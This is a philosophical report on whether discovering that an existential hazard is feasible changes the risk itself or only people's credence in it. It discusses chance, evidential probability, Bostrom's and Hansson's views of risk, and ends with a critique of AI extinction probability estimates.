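# Does learning whether a hazard is feasible change existential risk, or only our credence in it?

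## The question and the kinds of probability it involves

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Whether a project could cause one sometimes depends on an unknown fact of nature. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Investigating such a fact doesn't change it, but does change people's beliefs about it and often their plans.

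Suppose scientists fear that a planned project would set off a reaction that destroys the world. After a year of work on the physics, they prove that the reaction cannot happen. The reaction was impossible all along, whether or not they did the work. Did the study make people safer, or did people only learn that they were already safe? Both answers have some appeal, and the choice between them can affect funding, because a foundation that paid for the study to reduce existential risk would want to know whether the study reduced it at all.

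Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe, which leaves open what a risk is. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five technical uses of the word, among them an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, and its probability. Smoking illustrates all three. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face, smoking is itself a health risk, and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%. Someone who says that the scientists "removed a risk" could mean that they removed a cause, which is false because there was never one to remove, or that they lowered a probability, which may be true. To separate these meanings, this report uses *hazard* for a possible source of catastrophe, such as a physical reaction, a technology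 or an asteroid, and *existential risk* for the probability of an existential catastrophe. People disagree about which kind of probability that is.

### What "feasible" can mean

A hazard, or a technology that would protect people from one, is *feasible* if the laws of nature and attainable engineering allow it to work at all. In ordinary use, "feasible" can conflate whether nature allows the thing, whether anyone could build it, and whether anyone will.

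Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considers bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves, feed on organic matter and could eat up the biosphere. Physics and chemistry either permit such machines or they don't, and human decisions can't change which. Whether anyone could build one at a given time depends on the tools, money and earlier discoveries available. Whether anyone will build or release one depends on future decisions. Bostrom lists ways in which careful engineers could prevent an accident: they could leave out self-replication, make the robots depend on a rare chemical not found in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. He concludes that accidents could be extremely improbable in principle, but is less sure about what would happen in practice. He compares nuclear technology, which people could technically have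 used only for reactors, with no chance of destroying the planet, but which states also used for weapons and an arms race.

Only the question about nature has an answer that is wholly settled in advance, though people sometimes learn that answer by building the thing. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who, while trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice, created a modified mousepox virus with 100% mortality. Such a virus had always been biologically possible. The experiment showed that it was possible, that a laboratory could make it, and that somebody would, if only by accident. Cases like this are messy because the discovery and the danger come at the same time. The puzzle about the scientists is cleaner because they can already carry out their project and intend to, so the only unknown is how nature will behave.

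### Credence, evidential probability and chance

Mathematically, a probability is any assignment of numbers that obeys a few axioms. No number is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. The axioms do not determine what the numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a particular person's confidence, and a physical quantity that systems such as a radium atom have regardless of what anyone thinks.

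*Credence* is how strongly a particular person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evidential probability* is the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have based on the evidence available at a given time. *Chance* is the probability an event has in the world itself, regardless of what anyone believes.

A coin toss shows how chance can differ from credence and evidential probability. Before someone tosses a fair coin, an onlooker with no special information has a credence of 0.5 in heads, which is also the evidential probability and the chance. The coin then lands heads, and the thrower covers it before anyone can look. The onlooker's credence is still 0.5, as it should be, but the chance of heads is now 1 because the outcome is settled. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis considers a coin tossed at noon and writes that "What's past is no longer chancy."

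| | Onlooker's credence in heads | Evidential probability of heads | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the toss, coin still covered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After the thrower lifts the hand | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The toss moved the chance and left the onlooker's credence where it was. Lifting the hand moved the credence and left the chance alone. (Anyone who doubts that coins are truly random can use a radioactive atom instead, as Lewis suggests.)

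Credence and evidential probability agree throughout the table only because the onlooker is sensible. A gambler who feels lucky may have a credence of 0.9 in heads while the evidence supports 0.5. Evidential probability also depends on whose evidence counts. If the thrower peeks and sees heads, the probability of heads is 1 on her evidence and 0.5 on the onlooker's, so we can't say which is "the" evidential probability until we specify whose evidence we mean. The same is true when a laboratory keeps a safety study to itself.

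Chance can change over time. Lewis imagines a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start she has, say, a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 she has strayed and her chance is 26%, by 11:45 it is 78%, and at 11:49 she arrives and it is 100% from then on. Events changed her chance each time, but it also depended on facts that stayed the same, such as the layout of the walls, and she could have been wrong about those.

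Lewis connects the two ideas with what he calls the Principal Principle. Someone who is sure that the chance of heads is *x*, and who has no news of how the toss came out, should believe in heads to degree *x*. From this he derives an account of chance which makes it easy to set beside evidential probability:

- evidential probability of A = C(A | E)
- chance of A at time *t* = C(A | H and T)

Here C is the credence function of a reasonable person before any evidence comes in, and the upright bar means "given". E is the evidence people have, H is the complete history of the world up to time *t*, and T is the complete truth about how chances depend on history. The formulas differ only in the information to the right of the bar. When scientists learn something, they add to E. They cannot add to T, and they add to H only in that their learning it is itself an event, which can have consequences.

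What E includes depends on one's theory of evidence. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) equates evidence with knowledge, so once scientists know that a reaction is impossible, its probability on their evidence is 0.

Strictly, the scientists who "proved" their project safe may have changed only their own credences. A function that obeys the probability axioms assigns 1 to every logical truth, and so to whatever follows logically from the evidence. If the impossibility of a reaction follows from data that physicists already hold, then the evidential probability of the reaction was 0 before anybody did the calculation, because an ideally reasonable observer would not have needed it. A study that makes a new measurement can change the evidential probability too, because the measurement adds to the evidence.

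### A project with a 5% probability of catastrophe

Imagine a project that is ready to start. On the evidence available, its hazard is 10% likely to be feasible. If the hazard is feasible and the project goes ahead, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the reaction begins only if a certain atom decays in time. If the hazard is not feasible, catastrophe cannot follow from the project at all. A measurement that nobody has yet made would settle which it is. The overall probability of catastrophe is

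(0.10 × 0.50) + (0.90 × 0) = 0.05, or 5%.

The figures are illustrative, but people who study such risks do use numbers of this size. The Effective Altruism Forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggests that on first hearing of a possible threat to human survival, it can be reasonable to have about 10% credence that it will by default end in an existentially bad outcome. That 10% is the probability of the bad outcome itself, so it corresponds to the 5% here.

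The sum contains two kinds of probability. The 50% is a chance, while the 10% is a credence that reflects incomplete evidence about whether the hazard is feasible. Feasibility is already part of how the world works. In Lewis's terms, T includes the truth about what the chance of catastrophe would be after the project starts, so the chance that the hazard is feasible is either 1 or 0 today, as is the chance that the covered coin landed heads.

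In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way that things might be. The evidence leaves two sorts of possible world open. In one, the hazard is infeasible, and the chance of catastrophe if the project goes ahead is 0. In the other, it is feasible, and the chance is 0.5. The chance is 0.05 in neither sort. Lewis describes a similar case, in which someone believes to degree 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. The person should believe in heads to degree 62% (0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408) and bet accordingly, although 62% is not one of the three chances they think the coin might have.

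A second project will destroy the world if a well-understood random device gives one particular result out of twenty. The probability of catastrophe is again 5%, but it is 5% in every world that the evidence leaves open. Scientists could study the device for decades without changing that figure, unless somebody foresaw the result. Lewis calls this sort of uncertainty resilient. The uncertainty in the running example is not resilient, because the measurement would change the probability to 0 or 0.5. Anyone who must decide this afternoon faces the same 5% probability in both cases, but if they had a year, they could learn more only about the project with the unknown hazard.

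The two projects also look different in hindsight. People who run the one with the random device and survive can truthfully say that they were in danger and got lucky. Lewis's onlooker is in the same position in the afternoon, when a reliable witness reports heads. He is now nearly 100% confident in heads, but he is as sure as ever that the chance before noon was 50%. Scientists who discover that a hazard is infeasible have to revise their view of the past chance as well as the future one, because the chance of that reaction was also 0 last year. They can still say that the danger was real on the evidence they had, and a large part of the dispute is whether this is enough to make it a real *risk*.

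Published estimates of existential risk mostly resemble the 5%, and for a practical reason. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, contrast "objective" probabilities, by which they mean frequencies in past observations, with Bayesian ones, which are judgements that people update as evidence arrives. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency of human extinction to measure, and Rowe and Beard report that almost all scholars in the field accept the Bayesian kind. (A frequency is not a chance in Lewis's sense either. He applies chance to a single toss, whether or not there are other tosses like it.)

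Rowe and Beard point out that the probability of a catastrophe, unlike that of a coin landing heads, depends on what people do, which depends partly on how probable they think the catastrophe is. If they overestimate the probability, they will probably work harder to prevent the catastrophe and so make it less likely. Assessors usually handle this by assuming roughly "business as usual", with people about as committed to prevention as they were at the time of the estimate. The 5% figure similarly assumes that the project goes ahead. If its directors cancel it, the chance that it will cause a catastrophe drops to 0 even if the hazard is feasible.

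The question can be answered in three ways. The first answer is that learning whether a hazard is feasible changes only our credence, because the hazard was feasible or infeasible all along and finding out doesn't alter that. The second is that it changes existential risk itself, because the risk is relative to evidence and the evidence is now different. Bostrom's use of the best current subjective estimate supports this answer. The third is that the probability of catastrophe changes when people act on what they learn, for example by cancelling a project they would otherwise have run.

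## The view that learning changes only credence

A patient has a lump that her doctor thinks is 10% likely to be cancer, and the biopsy comes back clear. She has good reason to be relieved, but the biopsy did not cure her, just as a bad result would not have given her cancer. If she has no cancer now, she had none before the biopsy. Apart from leaving a small cut, the biopsy changed only what she and her doctor believed about her body.

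On one view, scientists who prove a feared reaction impossible have done the same thing for the world. Their study brings good news, and the news was true before they found it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The laws of nature fix whether the hazard is feasible.
2. Discovering a fixed fact does not alter it.
3. The risk people care about is how likely a catastrophe really is, whatever anyone believes.
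4. So discovering whether the hazard is feasible leaves that risk where it was.

Philosophers have defended parts of this argument separately, but nobody seems to have published the whole argument as applied to existential risk, so this version is a reconstruction. A remark by Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post on speculative risks, may come closest to stating it explicitly. He says that in hindsight overpopulation was not a major risk in the 1960s and 70s, although someone hearing the warnings then might reasonably have given them about 10% credence.

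### How firmly nature fixes the answer

Lewis's theory of chance gives the first premise strong support. In his formula, chance is reasonable credence given H (the world's history so far) and T (the truth about how chances depend on history). The chance of T itself follows at once:

chance of T at any time = C(T | H and T) = 1.

Anyone who takes T as given is certain of T. So, as Lewis points out, the truth about how chances work can't itself be a matter of chance. If T rules out the reaction, there was never any chance that T would be false, and an experiment doesn't determine by chance which physics is true.

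Some hazards depend on particular facts as well as laws. Whether an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, for example, depends on where it is and how fast it is moving. These facts belong to H, in which Lewis includes every detail of history, "no matter how hard it might be to discover", so the argument also applies to an asteroid that no telescope has found.

The premise is weaker when feasibility depends on engineering. To find out whether anyone could build a dangerous machine, a laboratory may develop the tools to build it, and those tools change what engineers can build. This problem doesn't arise for a reaction that people can already try to start.

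Lewis also saw a deeper difficulty. He hoped that all facts about the world, including its laws, come down to particular events. If they do, then the laws depend partly on future events, some of which have a chance of going differently. That is hard to reconcile with the result that T has no chance of being otherwise. The draft paper *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* describes this problem as nearly fatal to Lewis's approach until 1994, when he and others published a repair that involved revising the Principal Principle. The problem lends little support to the view that research makes hazards infeasible, because even if the laws depend on the whole of history, one more measurement is a minute part of it.

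### What research does to the numbers

The Principal Principle, which ties credence to known chances, also gives a rule for people who don't know the chance. Suppose a scientist with evidence E is unsure which of several numbers *x* is the chance of A. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should work out her credence in A under each hypothesis, multiply it by her credence in that hypothesis, and add up the results:

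C(A | E) = sum over *x* of C(chance of A is *x* | E) × C(A | chance of A is *x*, and E).

The Principal Principle says that the last term is just *x*. So

C(A | E) = sum over *x* of C(chance of A is *x* | E) × *x*.

Her credence is an average of the possible chances, weighted by how strongly she believes in each. In the running example, her 5% credence comes from a weight of 0.90 on a chance of 0 and a weight of 0.10 on a chance of 0.5.

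Now suppose that, before the decisive measurement, the scientists make a rough one that is right 90% of the time whether or not the hazard is feasible. A reading of "feasible" is as likely to come from a feasible hazard and a correct measurement (0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09) as from an infeasible hazard and a wrong measurement (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09). After such a reading, the scientists should therefore think the hazard 50% likely to be feasible. After a reading of "infeasible", they should think it about 1.2% likely (0.01/0.82).

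| What the scientists know | Weight on a chance of 0 | Weight on a chance of 0.5 | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rough reading says "infeasible" | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Rough reading says "feasible" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hazard certainly infeasible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard certainly feasible | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column changes from 0.05 to either 0 or 0.5 only because the weights change. The two possible chances, shown at the top of the middle columns, are the same on every line, and one of them was the true chance from the start.

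Someone who holds this view can therefore treat the 5% as an estimate of the risk rather than the risk itself. If a sealed box is equally likely to hold no coins or ten, the expected number of coins is five, but a person who opens the box and finds it empty hasn't removed five coins.

The estimate is still useful. Lewis thinks people can reasonably be guided by their firm opinions about chances or, where they have none, by their degrees of belief about chances. A defender of the view can agree that directors who must decide today should plan around 5%, but maintain that when the figure later falls to 0, they have corrected an estimate without making anyone safer.

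### Whether risk is a fact about the world

The third premise is the most contestable, though ordinary language partly supports it. *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a person who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain whether it could poison her, but since the species has no poison, there is no *risk* that it will. Hansson compares the relation between risk and uncertainty to the one between truth and belief. If the same usage applies to reactions, scientists who prove a reaction impossible have ended an uncertainty and discovered that there was no risk.

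Professional risk analysts, at least officially, also treat risk as objective. They often define it as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. According to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the standard model in the field takes this probability to be a frequency or a physical propensity, not merely a degree of belief. For a project that could kill eight billion people, a credence of 5% gives 400 million expected deaths. The chances from the running example give either 0 or 4 billion, and the analyst doesn't yet know which.

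Other uses of "risk" fit the view badly. In decision theory, people decide "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they don't. By that definition, the directors face no decision under risk until they learn the chance from the study, so the study would create the risk. Hansson also observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that where there is a risk, something must be unknown or have an unknown outcome. Someone who knows that a bridge will collapse tomorrow would hardly say there is a risk of it. So the snake example shows that people can use "risk" objectively, but not that they always do or that they should when they discuss extinction.

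Legal philosophers have a practical reason to care about the difference. If a factory leaks a chemical that makes some of its neighbours ill, the law must decide whether it owes anything to a neighbour who was exposed but stayed healthy. David McCarthy has suggested that people should be liable for imposing risks of harm. Stephen Perry, who defends an objective notion of risk, and Arthur Ripstein have criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with central features of negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, argue that these criticisms fail against McCarthy. Whoever is right, the parties need to know what risk the factory imposed on its neighbour. If a risk were only a credence, she would have faced a different risk for each opinion people held about the chemical. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* notes that people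 with different evidence and prior beliefs can reach different subjective probabilities, none of which is the "true" one.

The three theories of risk discussed in that paper use some form of *relative frequency* instead. On such a theory, a neighbour's 10% risk means that a tenth of the people relevantly like her fall ill. This is objective, but it doesn't fully support the view, because the same project can belong to classes with different frequencies. The scientists' project belongs to the class of projects whose hazards look 10% likely to be feasible, and perhaps 5% of those would end in catastrophe. It also belongs to the class of projects whose hazards are infeasible, and none of those would end in catastrophe. The study changes neither frequency, but someone still has to choose which one counts as the risk. If that choice depends on what people know about the project, then the risk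 depends on evidence after all. Lewis's chances avoid this problem because they apply to the single project.

There is a better argument for the third premise than how people use the word. Suppose that the study finds the hazard feasible, so the probability of catastrophe on the evidence rises to 50%. The directors then burn the data and erase everyone's memory of the result, so that the remaining evidence supports 5% again. They do not seem to have reduced existential risk by nine tenths, because the project will go ahead exactly as it would have, with the same physics and the same even chance of killing everyone. Someone who relativises risk to evidence can reply that readers of the story still have the evidence and should go on saying 50%. But anyone who gives that reply concedes that people who want to be safe want more than a low probability on whatever evidence they happen to hold.

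### If every chance is 0 or 1

A world is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In such a world, someone who knew all of H and T could work out the whole future, so every chance, as Lewis defines it, is 0 or 1. Lewis accepted this. *Chance and Context* (Handfield and Wilson 2014) quotes a postscript in which he asks how chance can be reconciled with determinism and answers that "it can't be done".

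This threatens the argument because it proves too much. Suppose that the world is deterministic, that engineers fit a shield to the project, and that no catastrophe follows. History and the laws guaranteed that the engineers would fit the shield, so the chance of catastrophe was 0 all along and the shield did not lower it. If the only risk that matters is chance, then shields, fire doors and vaccines do not reduce risk any more than the study did. The 50% chance in the running example would also be 0 or 1, because it came from an atom that may or may not decay in time, and a deterministic world would have settled that too.

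A defender who replies that the world is not deterministic is betting on a question that Handfield and Wilson regard as scientifically open. They also doubt that ordinary talk of chances should wait for the answer. A fairly tossed coin seems to have a 50% chance of landing heads whatever physicists discover about fundamental laws. If talk of such chances were useful only in an indeterministic world, a casino's earnings would be evidence about fundamental physics. Glynn complains that philosophers have often assumed without argument that determinism rules out chances between 0 and 1. Glynn points to classical statistical mechanics, which has deterministic laws but still produces probabilities in that range.

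One way to define such probabilities is to imagine replaying history many times with slightly different starting conditions, as Garfinkel does to explain the objective one of his two notions of probability. A spinning coin lands heads in about half of the replays, because tiny changes in the throw alter the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related account of risk by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which an event is risky if it happens in possible worlds close to the actual one, and the risk is smaller the further away the nearest such world is. On this account, a shield makes a difference again, because the world has to depart further from its actual course before disaster strikes.

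The view that learning changes only credence survives this move if the replays keep the laws of nature the same. An impossible reaction then happens in none of them, and a possible one happens in half. If the laws could vary too, the reaction might happen in 5% of the replays, and the replay probability would match the credence. It is reasonable to keep the laws fixed, because nudging an atom is a much smaller change than altering a law of physics. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is far from clear how to define the distance between possible worlds, and for some hazards the result depends heavily on which replays we count as close. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth next year. If the replays start last week, with small changes, it hits every time, but if they start a million years ago, it nearly always misses. Neither starting date is obviously the right one for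 measuring the risk.

Handfield and Wilson offer a different repair, which changes one item in Lewis's formula. They trace the trouble to his putting every detail of history into H, and they replace H with a less detailed body of fact, E:

chance of A = C(A | E and T).

For a coin, E might include its shape and that somebody tossed it normally, but leave out the positions of the air molecules. The chance of heads can then be 0.5 even if the molecules determine how the coin lands. Different choices of E give different chances, and a more detailed chance overrides a less detailed one for anyone who knows it. Which facts belong in E depends on the context, and Handfield and Wilson suggest they are the facts people *could* know.

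With this repair, the four-step argument still works for the physicists' reaction, because T is still in the formula and T settles whether the reaction can happen. But the repair causes trouble for the asteroid. Nobody could have known its path before telescopes were built, so the path was not in E and the chance of a collision might have been very small. Once astronomers have a telescope that could find the asteroid, its path belongs in E and the chance jumps to 1, perhaps before anyone has looked. This kind of chance is objective in that nobody's opinion can alter it, but it changes with people's ability to find things out. Defenders of the view who adopt this repair should probably limit their claim to hazards that depend on the laws alone.

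Precautions also make sense without intermediate chances. Engineers can compare what would happen with the shield to what would happen without it, and they don't have to claim that the chance of catastrophe fell on the day they fitted it. If the world would have ended without the shield and carries on with it, the shield prevented a catastrophe, even in a deterministic world where it was always going to be fitted.

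### The discovery and its effects

Making the same comparison for a study shows the main gap in the argument. The second premise is about the fact that scientists discover, and discovering that a reaction is feasible doesn't make it feasible. But the discovery is also an event, with its own effects. Similarly, a biopsy doesn't cure anyone, but patients have biopsies because a bad result can lead to an operation.

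The chance of 0.5 in the running example holds only *if the project goes ahead*. Suppose the hazard is feasible and the directors would cancel on learning this. Without the study, they run the project, which has a 0.5 chance of destroying the world. With the study, they cancel, and that chance is 0. The laws of nature and the hazard's feasibility are the same in both cases. So it does not follow from the premises that the discovery leaves the real risk unchanged, unless nobody behaves differently because of it.

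A defender can reply that the cancellation lowered the risk, not the learning. This is correct about what learning does by itself, and it is a useful warning against counting a reassuring result as a danger averted. But it fails as a general defence because causes usually work through intermediate steps. Pulling a trigger can cause a death even though the bullet does the killing. If the directors cancelled because of the study and would otherwise have gone ahead, then the study helped lower the risk.

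The argument does hold when the news can't affect what anyone does. Astronomers might discover an asteroid that nobody can deflect or survive. A project's directors might be determined to go ahead whatever the scientists report. Or the proof that a reaction is impossible might arrive the day after the experiment that people feared might set it off.

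## The view that existential risk is relative to the evidence

Even if the proof arrives the day after the experiment, most people would say that the experimenters had gambled with the world, and wouldn't accept "it turned out to be impossible" as an excuse. On the evidence-relative view, they took a 5% risk, because that was the probability their evidence supported at the time, and a later proof doesn't change what that evidence was.

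Bostrom took this position in 2002. He called the first atomic explosion the first human-made existential risk, although he added that we now know it could not have ignited the atmosphere. On his account, there is a risk if disaster has some subjective probability "given the knowledge and understanding available", even if it later turns out that there was no chance of it. By the same standard, he counted nuclear war as an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure it wouldn't exterminate humanity.

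Bostrom wrote that people must use their best current estimate "of what the objective risk factors are", so he didn't deny that there are objective facts about danger. Someone who thinks that learning changes only credence could describe the 5% the same way, but would disagree with Bostrom about whether to call the estimate or the thing estimated "the risk". In a footnote, Bostrom suggested that betting-market odds could illustrate what he meant by a best estimate, although nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

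"Some subjective probability" is such a low standard that, read literally, it would let one anxious person create an existential risk by worrying. Greaves imagines somebody who becomes much more pessimistic about humanity's future because of a tingle in the little finger, and points out that the tingle should not count as an existential catastrophe. It shouldn't raise existential risk either. Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives a stricter definition. It uses evidential probability, the credence of an ideally reasonable observer, which a tingling finger would not change.

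His example is a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If a traveller can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for her in the sense that matters to her decision, even if it is empty. She should stay out if the expected harm of entering outweighs the expected benefit. If she then shines a lamp inside and sees no lion, the cave becomes safe for her, although nothing in it has changed. Hansson reaches the opposite verdict about almost the same case, a grass snake that poses no risk even to a person who doesn't know it is harmless, so examples like these can't settle the dispute.

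Bostrom also noted in 2013 that probability is indexed to time. If E*t* is the evidence available at time *t*, then

existential risk at time *t* = C(catastrophe | E*t*).

On this view, existential risk in the running example is 5% before the measurement and 0 after scientists find that the hazard is infeasible, so they really have reduced it. If they find instead that the hazard is feasible, and the project is still going ahead, they have raised it to 50%.

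A proof that uses only old data is harder for this view to explain. An ideally reasonable observer would not have needed the proof, so it did not reduce the risk. But if the physicists before the first atomic test could in principle have ruled out ignition from what they already knew, the same reasoning implies that they faced no existential risk, which contradicts Bostrom's verdict. To keep that verdict, he needs an observer who reasons well but has only the theories and calculations of the time. His 2002 wording allows for this, because it mentions understanding as well as knowledge.

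### Deciding on the evidence available

The main argument for the evidence-relative view is that people can act only on the evidence they have. They estimate existential risk largely to decide what to do about it, so it seems wrong to define that risk as a quantity they can't know when they decide.

A well-known medical example supports the first part of this argument. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes a doctor, Jill, who must choose a drug for her patient John. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces the structure of the case to Donald Regan in 1980 and presents Michael Zimmerman's numerical version. John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell from her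 evidence which is which. Zimmerman gives a complete cure a value of 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100.

| Jill's option | What her evidence supports | Expected value | What would happen | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure, 50% death | −25 | Complete cure | 50 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure | 40 | Partial cure | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure, 50% death | −25 | Death | −100 |
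| No drug | Certain permanent illness | 0 | Permanent illness | 0 |

The expected value of drug A is (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25. Jill should obviously prescribe drug B. She also knows that B is not the best drug, since either A or C would cure John completely, so she can't be choosing the drug most likely to be best. She should weigh each drug's possible outcomes by how likely they are given her evidence.

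The example carries over to existential risk. Suppose engineers can run a machine in an old way, which is safe but works poorly, or in either of two new ways. One new way is safe and works very well, and the other destroys the world, but the engineers can't tell which is which. An adviser who knew all the chances would recommend the safe new way, but the engineers, who don't know them, should keep to the old way.

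Someone who identifies risk with chance can accept all of this. Her best estimate of the chance of disaster is also 50% for either new way, so she gives the engineers the same advice. Jackson's case shows that evidence should guide decisions, but we need a further argument to show that "risk" should refer to whatever guides them.

Zimmerman tries to supply the corresponding argument for "ought". A conscientious person, he says, never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Jill is conscientious and gives drug B, although she knows some other option would be better. He concludes that giving a drug that isn't the best can't be wrong, and that what people ought to do must depend on their evidence. Smith replies that the same reasoning would defeat Zimmerman's own view. She imagines a doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. Harry can do nothing or choose between two treatments, and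 he can't estimate the probability of any outcome. A reliable colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. But at worst, doing nothing will leave the patient with the tremor and without the use of a foot, while either treatment could leave her without the use of a hand, which is much worse. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing, although he knows this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard.

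Smith's reply also weakens the argument about existential risk. If we rule out chance because people often can't find out what it is, we may have to rule out the credence of an ideally reasonable observer too. A committee can have plenty of evidence and still not know what it supports. Feldman makes a similar complaint in ethics. Some utilitarians have moved to expected utility because people can't know which action will turn out best, but he argues that this doesn't solve their problem.

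It may be better to keep both notions, just as many philosophers would say that Jill objectively ought to give drug A and subjectively ought to give drug B. Zimmerman rejects this view because Jill wants to know what to do and she would get two answers. But the engineers wouldn't be confused if somebody told them that one of the two new ways is objectively safe and that both are too risky to try.

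### Whose evidence counts

If a laboratory secretly finds that the hazard is feasible, existential risk is 50% on the laboratory's evidence and 5% on everybody else's. If the finding leaked, the public's figure would rise to 50% and the laboratory's wouldn't change. It isn't clear whether a secret report counts as "available" evidence. When discussing which events are existential catastrophes, Greaves says that the evidence could be the speaker's own or that of humanity as a whole, and doesn't choose between them.

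For a practical decision, the natural choice of evidence is what the decision-makers know plus what they could easily find out. Otherwise, directors could keep the risk of their project low by refusing to read reports about its hazards. But the relevant evidence then depends on the decision being discussed and on how much effort counts as "easily".

The same difficulty arises for past predictions of doomsday. People in many periods have expected the world to end soon, and a note in Bostrom's 2013 paper allows that they may have faced existential risks in this sense. An ideally reasonable observer would reject some of these predictions, such as those resting on the word of one excited prophet. But a villager might have had priests, neighbours and books that all agreed the end was near, and no reason to distrust them. If her evidence supported a substantial probability of doom, then on this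 view she faced a substantial existential risk.

That fits badly with Bostrom's 2002 statement that there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from asteroids and comets. Perhaps he thinks no earlier belief in doomsday was reasonable. But if he was judging earlier centuries by modern evidence, he should judge 1945 the same way, and by modern evidence the first atomic explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere.

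A defender can reply that many ordinary quantities are relative. A passenger walking along a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and at another relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, the villager's risk was high relative to her evidence and 0 relative to ours, and anyone who knows the facts can agree with both statements. This reply seems right, but it leaves the question "Did the study reduce existential risk?" incomplete until somebody specifies whose evidence they mean and at what time.

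### Destroying the evidence

If existential risk is simply the probability of existential catastrophe on current evidence, then the directors who burned the alarming data and erased everyone's memory of the result really did cut existential risk by nine tenths.

The best reply is to judge an action by the evidence available when people choose it. When the directors decide whether to burn the data, they know that the hazard is feasible. On that evidence, the probability of catastrophe if they run the project is 50%, whether or not they burn the data. If they keep the data and a later board would read them and cancel the project, the probability falls to 0. So burning the data at best leaves the risk unchanged, and may prevent a later board from cancelling. The probability drops to 5% after the burning only because people have forgotten the evidence for a higher figure.

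This reply works, but it also applies to reassuring research. Suppose the directors will run the project whatever the scientists find. Before the measurement, the probability of catastrophe is 5% whether or not the study happens. By the standard used against the matches, the study does nothing to reduce existential risk, although the probability will fall to 0 if the result is reassuring.

Someone who makes risk relative to evidence could therefore mean either of two things by "reducing existential risk":

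- The probability on current evidence falls from one time to the next. A proof of infeasibility can reduce risk in this sense even if nobody acts on it, and so can burning the data.
- An action makes catastrophe less probable than it would otherwise be, judged by the evidence held beforehand. Neither the proof nor the fire reduces risk in this sense unless it changes what people do.

A foundation that funds safety studies should care about the second meaning, because it aims to prevent catastrophes. The first is still useful for updating estimates. Bostrom's time-indexed view leads directly to the first meaning, but his argument that evidence must guide decisions supports the second at least as well.

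### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

Even if evidential probability is the right quantity in principle, people may be unable to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases or by deduction from a trusted model. Insurers use induction when they predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can combine both methods for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a suitable class of past cases nor an adequate theory for extinction caused by AI, and they call the subjective estimates that remain "feelings dressed up as numbers".

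Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong forecasting record. The groups' outer estimates were at least a hundredfold apart, since a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to show up on the graph.

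It is also not easy to tell from track records which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

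They limit their conclusion to public policy and don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts. They argue that governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and shouldn't limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

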